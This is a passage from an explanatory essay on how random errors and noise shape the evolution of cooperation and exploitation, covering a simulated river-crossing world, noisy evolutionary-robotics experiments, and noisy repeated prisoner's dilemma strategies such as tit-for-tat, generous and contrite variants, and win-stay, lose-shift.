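An exploiter needs both of the builder's stones, while an agent that lays one itself needs only one more, so noise lowers the exploiter's average payoff twice as much. At ε = 0.6 both earn 0.8 on average, and above that level laying one stone earns more than laying none. Sharing, where both agents normally lay one stone, is more robust because neither gains by changing at any noise level. Even at ε = 1, where the partner acts completely at random, laying one stone earns 0.73, compared with 0.70 for two stones and 0.67 for none.

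But on these payoffs, it takes a lot of noise to make exploitation unprofitable. At ε = 0.05, the builder occasionally slips, but an exploiter beside it still earns 0.092 more than an agent that lays one stone, compared with 0.1 more without noise.

The limit also depends on how much an agent loses by failing to cross. If that loss is L, exploiting stops being the best reply to a builder at ε = 0.3/L. In the river world L is 0.5, so the limit is 0.6. In the simplified payoff table in Barnes and colleagues' 2020 article, an agent gets nothing for the resource on its own bank, so L is 1 and the limit falls to 0.3. Under that table sharing also has a limit, because above ε = 0.6 an agent does best to lay both stones itself.

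So far only the partner slips. If the agent also slips, laying a random number of stones with probability ε, its average payoff when it slips is the same whatever its rule. This shrinks every payoff difference between rules by the factor 1 − ε but leaves their order unchanged. At ε = 0.2, with both agents slipping, an exploiter's advantage over an agent that lays one stone falls from 0.1 to about 0.053. An agent's own slips therefore weaken selection, and only its partner's slips can change which rule is best. *A Cybernetic Perspective on the Role of Noise* (Seth, 1999) reports that the effect of noise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also depends critically on where it enters.

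### Why one trial is different from many

The limit of 0.6 applies if selection compares average payoffs. The algorithm in the river experiments instead gives three agents one trial each and removes the worst, which makes it much harder for noise to get rid of exploiters.

Take a contest between one exploiter and two agents that lay one stone each, all with partners that normally lay two. The exploiter comes last only if its partner lays fewer than two stones and both of the other agents get across. If the partners slip independently, the probability of this is

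(2ε/3) × (1 − ε/3)²

At ε = 0.8, an exploiter earns less on average than its rivals (0.73 against 0.77) but comes last in only 29% of contests, compared with a third for an agent with no advantage. Its probability of coming last stays below 30% at every noise level, so exploiters would keep spreading even where their average payoff is lower. They usually win by a little (1.0 against 0.9) and occasionally lose by a lot (0.5 against 0.9), but the size of the loss has no effect because the algorithm uses only who came last.

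Sharing could still survive a great deal of noise once both populations had adopted it. If the partners normally lay one stone, a lone exploiter comes last with probability (1 − ε/3)³, which stays above one third until ε reaches about 0.92. Even so, noise may do little to turn exploitation into sharing under this algorithm.

Averaging each agent's fitness over many trials would restore the limit of 0.6. The number of trials could therefore determine whether the same noise leads to sharing or exploitation. Partners are sometimes unreliable even without action noise. Barnes and colleagues note that mutation periodically produces less fit agents, some of which fall into the river, so an exploiter will sometimes meet a partner that builds nothing.

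### Random steps beside deadly water

Replacing a stone count simplifies the arithmetic, but a program would more naturally randomize single steps. A river agent can move one cell per time step. If 5% of its steps are random, only 13% of its 40-step paths contain no random steps (0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13).

Most of these errors would be harmless, because the controller can steer towards its target from any cell and 500 time steps allow plenty of detours. But an error at the water's edge can drown the agent. On a straight bank, three of the eight cells around an agent are water. If a random step is equally likely to lead to any of the eight, the agent drowns with probability 3ε/8 on each step it takes there, or 1.9% at ε = 0.05.

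Builders would run this risk more often than exploiters. An agent that builds alone must go to the edge at least three times, twice with a stone and once to cross, while an exploiter must go only once. If each visit lasts one step, the builder drowns in 5.5% of trials and the exploiter in 1.9%. Longer visits, or a random step off the side of the bridge, would increase the risk.

Building alone brings only 0.2 more than staying on the home bank, while a builder that drowns after collecting its first resource ends up with between −0.5 and −0.8, depending on how many stones it has laid. Even with only three steps at the edge, building stops being worthwhile when somewhere between 12% and 16% of steps are random. Noise in single steps could therefore reduce exploitation in an unwelcome way, by stopping agents from building so that there are no builders to exploit.

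Evolution can do little to fix this by keeping agents at a safe distance from water. Only positive activity spreads across the controller's grid, so an agent that avoids water does not also avoid the grass beside it and may walk along the bank.

Researchers could avoid most of the drownings by making the noise depend on how the agent rates its options. Programmers can train a network so that the strength of each output reflects the expected value of that action, then let chance choose mostly between actions of similar value. Game developers are interested in such methods because opponents can exploit a predictable player, and the method also works for teams of agents. In the river world, this noise would rarely send an agent into water it rates badly, but it could still make a builder less predictable.

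Comparing the deadly river with the protected one, where water is only an obstacle, is another way to separate the two effects. A random step at the protected river's edge would waste a little time but kill nobody. If noise reduced building only at the deadly river, the danger of drowning would be the reason. If sharing replaced exploitation at both rivers, unreliable partners would be the better explanation.

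### Walking robots with noisy motors

Researchers often add motor noise to robot simulations because real motors never do exactly what a controller commands. In *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) compared this noise with random changes in a robot's starting posture. They evolved neural networks to control five simulated bodies, from a hopper with three motorised joints to a humanoid with 17. Each robot was alone on a flat surface and had up to 1,000 steps to travel as fast as it could. They ran each condition ten times.

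Randomness makes fitness partly a matter of luck, and Carvalho and Nolfi devised a way to measure how much. They scored the same population twice and compared the two rankings. The measure is the average change in rank, divided by the largest change possible. It is 0 if the rankings agree, and about 0.333 if they are unrelated. The share of the ranking that reflects ability rather than luck is then

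(0.333 − measured value) / 0.333

When starting postures varied by 0.1 radians, this share was 25% for the hopper and 3% for the humanoid. In a population of 40 hoppers, a share of 25% means the average robot moved about 10 places between the two rankings, compared with 13 if the rankings were unrelated. Even so, with rewards designed for evolution, every body except the humanoid evolved an effective way of moving. When the researchers cut the variation to 0.03 radians, most humanoid runs succeeded as well.

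Evolution can evidently make progress even when most differences in fitness are due to luck. The scores of agents with unreliable partners would also depend heavily on chance, so an unreliable partner need not prevent evolution from finding a good reply, provided the reply has an advantage under the selection rule in use.

Carvalho and Nolfi added a random number to every motor command. They set its variance to 0.01, 0.3 or 0.6, or increased it during a trial or over the generations. When they used rewards designed for reinforcement learning, which give a robot a bonus for every step it stays upright, many robots evolved to stand still and collect about 1,000 points. This was less common with a variance of 0.3 than with 0.01. Robots evolved at 0.3 also did better than those evolved at 0.01 when the researchers tested both at 0.01, so the extra noise had improved the controllers. Gradually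 increasing the noise brought no further benefit.

Not every robot gained. With the rewards designed for evolution, the ant robots showed no detectable difference between the noise conditions (p = 0.138).

Reducing the variation in starting posture from 0.1 to 0.03 radians also helped the ant and the halfcheetah (a two-legged runner) evolve walking instead of standing still, despite the bonus for staying upright. Standing still therefore became rarer with more noise in the motors and with less noise in the starting posture. A general rule that randomness helps evolution explore cannot explain both results.

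Carvalho and Nolfi conclude that robots tolerate motor noise much better than varied starting postures. They suggest that a robot can correct small errors as it moves, while an awkward starting posture affects it all at once. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because they tested heavy motor noise only on the hopper, the halfcheetah and the ant, where varied postures had mattered least. They did not test it on the humanoid, which had failed with varied postures.

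A robot that stands still resembles a river agent that stays on its own bank, because both are safe and moderately rewarded. Whether noise would help the river agent depends on why it helped the robot. Carvalho and Nolfi attribute the benefit to noisy scores, which occasionally let weaker individuals reproduce and so keep the population from getting stuck. That could happen in the river world too. But motor noise may also have made standing still less rewarding, because a robot that is constantly pushed has to act to stay upright. In the river world, random steps would instead make staying put relatively more rewarding, because they are harmless on the home bank but dangerous at the water.

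In the same study, averaging over more trials didn't always help. Carvalho and Nolfi scored robots on 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 trials and increased the computing time in proportion, so that extra trials didn't reduce the number of generations. More trials improved the hopper, the ant and the humanoid, made no detectable difference to the halfcheetah, and made the walker worse. The researchers suspect that averaging favours mediocre but reliable behaviour over behaviour that is usually excellent but occasionally fails. Laying one stone beside a noisy builder is more reliable than exploiting the builder, so averaging over more trials could help anyone who wants agents to share.

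### Noise that makes a shortcut unreliable

Researchers in evolutionary robotics have long used noise to keep controllers from depending on features of a simulation that they should ignore. Seth's *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* describes a method by Nick Jakobi that divides a simulation into two parts. The first contains the features that a robot's behaviour may need to use, such as the way its sensors respond to a wall. The programmer adds some noise to these so that a controller can cope with the differences between the simulation and reality. The second contains artefacts of the simulation and details that are irrelevant or hard to model. The programmer makes these so unreliable that a controller cannot succeed if it depends on them.

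Seth used this method to test whether noise also changes the behaviour that evolves. The robot was a Khepera, a small wheeled machine, in a walled arena with a light in one corner. Black paint on the floor around the light marked an area where the robot's simulated battery recharged. The robot scored points for moving fast and keeping away from walls, but none while it was charging. It got no direct reward for returning to the charging area, but recharging let it live longer and collect more points.

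In the noisy version, noise affected the sensor readings, the robot's position and direction, and its turns. The sizes of the arena and the charging area also varied between trials. In the other version, nothing varied between trials and there was very little noise within them. The noise in position and turning is close to action noise, because the robot ends up somewhere other than where its wheel commands would have taken it. But Seth raised all the noise together, so we can't tell from the results how much the noise in position and turning contributed.

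Seth then examined six robots evolved with high noise and six evolved with low noise, all in simulations with little noise. Under normal conditions, both groups found the charging area repeatedly and followed similar paths. The groups behaved differently when Seth removed the light or the black paint. The robots evolved with low noise kept driving in straight lines and turning when they met a wall, which brought them back to the charging area from time to time because the arena was so predictable. Without the paint, the robots evolved with high noise went to where the charging area should have been and searched around it. Without the light, they began to circle as if trying to find it.

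Their neural networks differed in a similar way. Neurons in the robots from the noisy simulation responded to the light and the battery level, while those in the other robots responded mainly to walls. The controllers evolved with noise also worked in real Kheperas without adjustment, and those evolved without it did not. All twelve robots were tested under the same low noise, so the differences must come from the controllers that had evolved.

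High noise also made evolution faster. Robots in the low-noise simulation eventually became just as fit, but took many more generations. Seth tentatively suggests that noise makes the simple wall-following strategy unworkable, so the population never spends time on it. Noise may also smooth out the differences in fitness between good strategies. Seth does not claim that any behaviour needs noise to evolve.

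These robots were alone, but a partner's bridge can serve as a shortcut much as a predictable wall can. An exploiter can ignore the stones only because another agent reliably lays them. If the bridge is often missing, agents that can use stones themselves have an advantage. If the aim is to evolve agents that can cope alone, applying Jakobi's method would probably mean making partners unreliable on purpose.

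The two cases differ in how much advantage the shortcut gives. Seth's simple and complex robots were about equally fit without noise, so noise only had to make the simple strategy slightly worse to favour the complex one. In the river world, exploiting a builder has a payoff 0.1 higher than laying one stone and 0.3 higher than building alone. If an agent that fails to cross still gets 0.5, building alone overtakes exploitation in average payoff only at ε = 0.9, well above the level at which laying one stone overtakes it.

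### Noise inside the controller

Noise can also enter between an agent's senses and its actions. *Neural noise* is random change in the activity of the agent's network, so the agent may respond differently to the same situation at different times. *Neural Noise Induces the Evolution of Robust Behaviour by Avoiding Non-functional Bifurcations* (2008) reports on simulated agents that evolved to move towards a light with this noise in their networks. The researchers then tested the evolved agents with various disturbances and at several noise levels. Agents that had evolved with noise were more robust, and some still worked when the noise was off.

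A controller that evolves with random actions could come to depend on them, for instance if it needs random movements to get out of corners. It would then fail in a test without random actions even though it did well during evolution. Such a test could therefore underrate agents that have adapted to randomness, which is a reason to test with random actions as well.

In *Controller Noise and the Evolution of Exploration and Exploitation*, Ragusa, Schossau and Hintze (2019) added noise to the agents' sensors, outputs and hidden states (the internal values that the controller carries from step to step). The agents had to explore and navigate, and "exploitation" in the title does not mean free-riding. Low to moderate noise greatly improved the agents that evolved, but the benefit shrank as the task placed more weight on exploration.

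This is the reverse of what one would expect if noise helped mainly by making agents wander into new places, since it would then be most useful in tasks that reward exploration. Perhaps such tasks already force agents to evolve varied behaviour, so noise adds less. Noise may also help by weeding out fragile controllers, as it did with Seth's robots. In either case, the benefit doesn't come simply from randomly moving agents covering more ground.

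Action noise looks more helpful in the studies of evolved controllers than in Hollenstein and colleagues' study of single learners, whose scores mostly fell as the noise rose. This may be partly because evolution and learning use noisy experience differently. But the evolutionary studies also used tasks with a simple but poor solution, such as standing still or bouncing off walls, and noise is likely to look helpful where it keeps agents from settling on such a solution.

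### Changes that the agent did not cause

A partner's random behaviour would look to a river agent like the world changing by itself. For example, a half-finished bridge would appear or fail to appear for no visible reason. An experiment with single agents comes close to this situation.

*Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior* (Lakhman and Burtsev, 2012) places agents in an abstract world of eight switches. An agent can flip one switch per time step, and it earns a reward for completing certain sequences of flips. After each success, the reward for that sequence drops and takes 30 steps to recover, so an agent collects more reward by alternating between several goals. Populations of 250 agents evolved for 5,000 generations, and each agent lived alone in its own world for 250 steps.

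In half of the comparison, only the agent could change the switches. In the other half, each switch also had a 0.85% chance of flipping by itself at every step, which adds up to about 17 random flips in a lifetime, or one every 15 steps. Agents that evolved with these random flips collected significantly more reward and usually had a wider range of behaviour. Lakhman and Burtsev argue that an agent that may suddenly find itself in a new state has to be able to reach its goals from many starting points. But when they made the random flips much more frequent, performance dropped sharply because no strategy could run for long without interruption.

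The researchers do not report how agents that evolved in the changing world performed in a stable one. Some of the agents' extra reward may have come from the changes themselves, which could have moved them out of unproductive routines. The evidence that they evolved better controllers is therefore weaker than in the studies by Carvalho and Nolfi and by Seth, which tested robots evolved at different noise levels under the same conditions.

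Another difference between a partner and a set of switches is that the partner evolves. The switches flipped at the same rate whatever the agents did, so a population could adapt to them once and for all. If a river population adapts to an unreliable builder by laying one stone, builders on the other side can earn 0.9 − ε/6 instead of 0.7 by also laying only one. Both populations would then have moved from exploitation to sharing, and sharing could persist even if the noise stopped. But the first step requires laying one stone to do better than exploiting. Even very heavy noise might not make that happen under a contest that removes the worst of three after a single trial.

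## Do mistakes destroy cooperation between agents that remember each other?

A river agent can't tell who left a bridge unfinished, so it can't punish its partner for a mistake. Agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds can do so, and one mistake may then affect many later moves. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds. Cooperating can benefit a player in this game because the partner may cooperate in return, which biologists call direct reciprocity.

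The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the second tournament's 63 surviving programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions. In these tournaments, however, every player carried out the move its program chose. When Knight and colleagues added noise, several lesser-known programs did well.

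In this field, an error usually turns a move into its opposite, and the error rate e is the probability that this happens. An exploration rate of ε therefore has the same effect as e = ε/2. The payoffs below are Axelrod's: T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Bob, have been cooperating and Ann defects by mistake. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his cooperation. Then Ann copies Bob's defection and Bob copies her cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting, and each earns 2.5 per round on average instead of 3.

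Only another mistake can end this alternation. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another mistake restarts the alternation.

The long-run result follows from a short calculation. Each move is a copy of the partner's last move, and each copy goes wrong with probability e. If a player cooperates with probability c in one round, the partner cooperates in the next with probability

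c × (1 − e) + (1 − c) × e

The distance of this value from one half is 1 − 2e times the distance of c from one half. After n rounds, the probability of cooperation is therefore

1/2 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ / 2

For any error rate between 0 and 1, the second term shrinks to zero and the cooperation rate settles at one half. *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2013) shows that the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, so each earns an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

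A smaller error rate only delays the decline. At e = 1%, cooperation falls to 75% after 34 rounds and averages 62% over a 200-round game. At e = 0.1%, the average over 200 rounds is still 91%. Whether rare mistakes ruin tit-for-tat in practice therefore depends on how long the partners stay together.

### Three ways to end a feud

*Generous tit-for-tat* always returns cooperation but answers a defection with cooperation in a share g of cases. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner, but too much makes defection profitable. Suppose a player with a generous partner defects once on purpose. It earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. It then cooperates again, but the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, and in that case it gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3 × (1 − g), so the defection does not pay as long as

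2 ≤ 3 × (1 − g), or g ≤ 1/3

A player who always defects earns 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g per round, which is below 3 when g is less than 1/2. The first limit, g = 1/3, is stricter, so it is the highest safe rate of forgiveness. In the donation game, with cost c and benefit b, the same reasoning gives g = 1 − c/b. In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), Nowak and Sigmund found that generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of about 1/3 eventually took over their simulated populations.

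*Contrite tit-for-tat* retaliates against unprovoked defections but accepts punishment for its own. If Ann defects by mistake, Bob retaliates once. Ann cooperates anyway because she started it, so Bob goes back to cooperating too.

*Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. This means it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Ann's slip earns her 5, so she defects again, while Bob earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch to cooperation.

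The table shows the moves after Ann's slip, with hers first (C for cooperation and D for defection).

| Both players use | Slip | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D (or C, C with probability 1/3) | Ann forgives with probability 1/3 if Bob retaliated | and so on |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
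| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

A player that looks only at its partner's last move cannot tell whether a defection was unprovoked or a response to its own mistake. Generous tit-for-tat handles this by forgiving some defections at random, and the other two by also considering their own last move. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, only three of the 16 rules that respond to the last round without using chance cooperate fully with a copy of themselves when errors are rare. One is win-stay, lose-shift, another always cooperates, and the third defects only after both players have defected. Of these, only win-stay, lose-shift can be stable.

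Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from a mistake only if the players move at the same time. If they take turns and Ann defects by mistake, Bob defects because his last move differed from hers. Ann then sees two defections and cooperates, but Bob sees two different moves and defects. The moves then repeat as defect, defect, cooperate until another mistake. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when players take turns and make errors, every stable cooperative rule with one round of memory must use chance. Cooperation tends to evolve less than with simultaneous moves, though the difference is fairly small. This matters for robots and grid worlds, where agents often respond to each other in turn.

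Some of Axelrod's contestants had already considered feuds. Otto Borufsen's program behaved much like tit-for-tat but had routines for escaping alternating and mutual defection. When Knight and colleagues repeated the tournament many times, it won 31% of the repetitions, more than any program except tit-for-tat.

### The price of forgiveness

Each repair restores cooperation between partners who want it, but they differ in what they give a player who always defects. These are the average payoffs in a very long game when 1% of all moves go wrong:

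| Strategy | Cooperation with a copy of itself | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against an always-defector | What the always-defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 98% | 2.98 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 97% | 2.97 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97% | 2.95 | 0.54 | 2.99 |
| Always cooperate | 99% | 2.99 | 0.04 | 4.94 |

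Two always-defectors earn 1.03 each. A generous player therefore loses a third of its payoff against one, while a tit-for-tat player loses almost nothing.

In a well-mixed population of always-defectors, tit-for-tat players earn more than the defectors once they make up 0.8% of the population, while generous players must make up 36%. A strict strategy can therefore get cooperation started where a forgiving one would die out, even though the forgiving one does far better once most players reciprocate.

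Win-stay, lose-shift never becomes established with these payoffs, because it cooperates with a defector every other round. Without errors, the defector would average (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as two cooperators earn. Errors reduce the cooperators' payoff to 2.95 but the defector's only to 2.99, so the defector earns slightly more. In the donation game, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if the benefit is at least twice the cost. Its success in a simulation may therefore depend on the payoffs the researcher chose.

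Contrition looks like the best way to restore cooperation after a mistake, since it doesn't lower a player's payoff against a defector. But it only works if players know when they have made a mistake.

### Wrong moves and wrong impressions

An execution error changes what a player does, while a perception error changes what a player believes its partner did. For example, Bob cooperates, but Ann registers a defection. Among robots, a slipping wheel would cause an execution error and a faulty sensor would cause a perception error.

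For two tit-for-tat players, the difference between execution errors and perception errors hardly matters. If execution errors occur at rate e and perception errors at rate d, a reply is wrong with probability e + d − 2ed, and the rate of cooperation still ends up at one half.

However, Ioannou and Nompelis (2009) point out in *Algorithmic Bounded Rationality, Optimality And Noise* that contrite players can recover only from execution errors. If Ann wrongly believes that Bob has defected, she retaliates and considers this justified. Bob knows that he did nothing wrong, so he punishes her. She takes his punishment for a new attack and retaliates again, and the two feud as ordinary tit-for-tat players would.

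The other repairs work for both kinds of error. A generous player forgives a third of imagined defections. A win-stay, lose-shift player who imagines a defection defects in the next round. This has the same effect as an execution error in that round, and the pair recovers in the usual way.

Perception errors also give unconditional defectors an advantage. An always-defector ignores its partner's moves, so misperceiving them doesn't change what it does, while a reciprocator sometimes mistakes defection for cooperation and rewards it. If 1% of observations are wrong and all moves are carried out correctly, an always-defector earns 1.04 against tit-for-tat, which earns 0.99. With perfect observation, tit-for-tat gets the same long-run payoff as any partner, but *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that this guarantee generally fails when players can misperceive moves.

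Execution errors, by contrast, make an always-defector cooperate now and then, which helps its partner.

### What evolves when players make errors

Wu and Axelrod, in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), added the three repairs to the programs from the second tournament and let 1% of moves go wrong. Generous tit-for-tat did very well while most of its opponents were poorly adapted to errors. As those opponents died out, contrite tit-for-tat became more effective, and win-stay, lose-shift was unreliable. This agrees with the payoffs above, where contrition restores cooperation at least as well as generosity and gives defectors much less.

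Their simulation changed the shares of existing programs but created no new ones. Kristian Lindgren had already let new strategies evolve in 1991. His players made occasional mistakes and could mutate to remember more of their own and their opponents' past moves, as Arthur describes in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*. In his later *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models*, Lindgren varied mistakes and misunderstandings, and in one model a very robust error-correcting strategy evolved.

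Other researchers evolved finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states. Miller's 1996 paper *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* compared machines that received perfect and imperfect reports of their opponents' moves and found significant differences in the strategies that evolved. Ioannou and Nompelis note that the imperfect reports did not drastically reduce cooperation.

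Their own machines had up to eight states and made execution and perception errors at the same rate. In each generation, 30 machines played about 200 rounds against each other and against copies of themselves. The best 20 survived, and mutated copies of successful machines filled the other 10 places. The researchers ran this 500-generation simulation 40 times for each error rate.

The table gives the average payoff in the last generation. The average payoff in a round is 2 higher under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, and 1.5 higher when only one player cooperates. We can use these differences to work out how much cooperation is possible at each payoff in the table.

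| Rate of each error | Final average payoff | Possible range of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.85 | 85–93% |
| 0.5% | 2.65 | 65–83% |
| 1% | 2.54 | 54–77% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 32–48% |
| 4% | 1.44 | 15–22% |

Ioannou and Nompelis also switched the errors on or off halfway through some runs, which helps separate the immediate damage from the effect of changes in the machines' rules. Machines that had evolved without errors earned 2.77 just before errors began at a rate of 4%, and 1.85 one generation later. Their earnings didn't recover with further evolution, and had fallen to 1.51 by the end. Machines that had evolved with errors earned 1.34 just before the errors stopped and 1.37 one generation later. They had evolved to defect, so they kept defecting after the errors stopped. Their average reached 2.72 only after another 250 generations.

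At a 4% error rate, the most common winner cooperated for one round, defected for the next four and then repeated the cycle, whatever its partner did. Without errors, copies of this machine earn 1.4 per round against each other, but a machine that always defects would earn 1.8 against them, so the cycling machine seems unlikely to last. In Ioannou's later experiments, a machine that always defects usually won at this error rate. The table shows how many of 30 runs it won.

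| Error rate | Both kinds | Perception only | Execution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 3% | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| 4% | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| 10% | 27 | 26 | 25 |

The lowest error rate at which always-defect won at least half of the runs was 2% each with both kinds of error, 3.9% with perception errors alone and 5.3% with execution errors alone. Ioannou suspects that two sources of uncertainty together add extra randomness, but simply adding the two error rates may explain the lower threshold. With both at 2%, a tit-for-tat reply goes wrong in 3.92% of cases, almost exactly the threshold for perception errors alone.

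These machines also could not use contrition, one of the repairs, because their next state depended only on their current state and the partner's move, so they had no record of their own errors. This may be one reason defection won so easily. Agents that can observe their own actions, as many robots can, might withstand more execution errors than these results suggest.

Chance can also be part of a strategy. In *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, Kuan and Salecha (2020) evolved automata that move from state to state with certain probabilities. Mutation could change these probabilities, but the researchers added no errors. They ran 30 trials for each of nine selection schemes, with 20 machines evolving over 1,000 generations in each trial. Cooperation consistently emerged in the four schemes where only the highest-scoring machines survived,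 but it failed to become dominant where chance decided survival.

Most of the cooperative populations ended up close to "grim trigger", a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. In the run that Kuan and Salecha analysed in detail, early machines mixed cooperation with occasional defections. Other machines became less and less forgiving in response, until machines no longer benefited from defecting.

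Such a strategy would cope badly with errors. At e = 1%, one of two grim players makes an error after about 50 rounds on average, which ends their cooperation. But errors are probably not the only reason grim trigger fails to evolve, because Ioannou and Nompelis found no machines of this type among their most common winners even without errors.

### Errors can expose players who cooperate with anyone

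Without errors, unconditional cooperators and reciprocators behave identically as long as nobody defects, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. An always-defector then has many players to exploit. Errors make the two behave differently, and the result depends on which other strategies are in the population.

Errors give unconditional cooperators an advantage in a population of tit-for-tat players. At an error rate of 1%, an unconditional cooperator earns 2.96 per round with a tit-for-tat partner because it never retaliates, while two tit-for-tat players earn only 2.25 each. As unconditional cooperators spread, the population becomes easier for defectors to invade.

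Unconditional cooperators do badly among win-stay, lose-shift players. When a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by accident and earns 5, it keeps defecting until another error occurs. In the long run, it cooperates only half of the time. The unconditional cooperator earns 1.52 against such a partner, whereas two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2.95 each. Errors here remove the players that a defector could most easily exploit, but they do so by letting win-stay, lose-shift players exploit them first.

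Unconditional cooperators earn 2.97 against generous tit-for-tat at g = 1/3, the same as two generous players earn with each other, so selection hardly distinguishes between the two strategies.

### Longer memories and larger populations

Recent models support the view that errors harm simple reciprocity more than they harm cooperation in general. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, calculated how large the benefit of cooperation must be, relative to its cost, before players on a network cooperate more than half the time. They assumed that selection is weak and new strategies rarely appear.

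In a network where cooperation between players who meet only once requires a benefit of ten times the cost, repeating the game forever without errors lowers the requirement. According to the formula of Sun and colleagues, it falls to 3.4 times the cost if players respond deterministically to only their partner's last move, and to 1.9 times if they also consider their own. With any errors at all, players who consider only their partner's last move need a benefit of ten times the cost again. This sudden change fits the behaviour of tit-for-tat, whose cooperation rate drops from 100% to 50% at any positive error rate if the game never ends.

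Players who consider both their own move and their partner's keep some advantage while errors are rare. When errors are frequent, repetition makes cooperation harder for these players, and it becomes better to consider only the partner's move, because extra information helps only if it is reliable.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports the most favourable results so far. In populations of 1,000 players with frequent mutation, strategies that remember two rounds reached almost the highest possible payoff in prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games. Where mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, the winning strategies keep cooperating with cooperators and correct mistakes.

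Every strategy in Nowak's main simulations had at least a 0.01% chance of making the opposite move. At that rate, two players together make about one mistake every 5,000 rounds, so they have a long time to benefit from restoring cooperation after each one. Defectors began to win half of Ioannou's runs when machines made mistakes 200 times as often, in populations of only 30. Nowak's results held over a range of error rates, as long as errors did not become too frequent. In populations of 100, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas even when errors were as rare as in the main simulations, so mistakes are not always what keeps cooperation from evolving.

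## Can trying random strategies free a population from defection?

Unlike a mistake, strategy exploration changes a player's strategy, so it can bring reciprocators back into a population that has lost them. Most models combine exploration, at a rate μ, with imitation of another player, called the role model. Many use the Fermi rule, the copying formula of Song and colleagues, in which the strength of selection, β, determines how much a difference in payoff affects the chance of copying.

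### With two strategies, exploration only replaces lost cooperators

Suppose the players in a well-mixed population meet once for a donation game, and a share x of them cooperates. Everyone receives b × x on average, and cooperators also pay c. Defectors therefore lead by c, however many cooperators there are. Imitation removes cooperators at a rate of about c × x × (1 − x), while exploration changes their share by μ × (1/2 − x). If μ is much smaller than c, the two balance at

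x ≈ μ / (2c)

At μ = 0.01 and c = 0.5, only 1% of the players cooperate. The formula follows from the replicator-mutator equation, which adds random switching to the standard equation for selection. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) gives a two-strategy version of this equation. Under the Fermi rule, tanh(βc/2) replaces c. This value never exceeds 1, so the share of cooperators falls only to μ/2 under strong selection. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) gives the same figure.

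This result doesn't require imitation. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026), players compare their payoff with what their other option would have earned. When the gain from cooperating doesn't depend on what others do, cooperation moves linearly towards one half as exploration increases, whether it started above or below, but exploration doesn't change which option has the higher payoff.

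Exploration can do more only if the defectors' advantage depends on which other strategies are in the population. This requires additional strategies, such as punishing defectors or responding to a partner's earlier moves.

### A steady supply of punishers

*Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) simulates 100 players who form random groups of five. Each contributor pays 1 into a common pot, which triples in value before all five share it equally. A contributor gets back only 0.6 of its own payment, so defecting saves 0.4. Punishers contribute and also pay 0.3 to fine each defector in their group 1. In some versions, players can stay out of the game as "loners", with a fixed income of 1. Players always copy a role model who earned more, as they would under the Fermi rule with an extremely high β.

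When exploration is very rare, punishment alone does not help. In a population of punishers, nobody defects, so cooperators who never punish earn as much as the punishers and can replace them by chance. Defectors then take over, and no other strategy can displace them.

A population can escape defection if players have the option to stay out. These loners earn more than defectors who have nobody to exploit, and once most players stay out, a few contributors can earn more than the loners. Without punishment, the population spends half its time with everybody staying out, a quarter with everybody cooperating, and a quarter with everybody defecting. If players can also punish, a population of M players consists entirely of punishers for (2 + M)/(8 + M) of the time, or 94% when M is 100.

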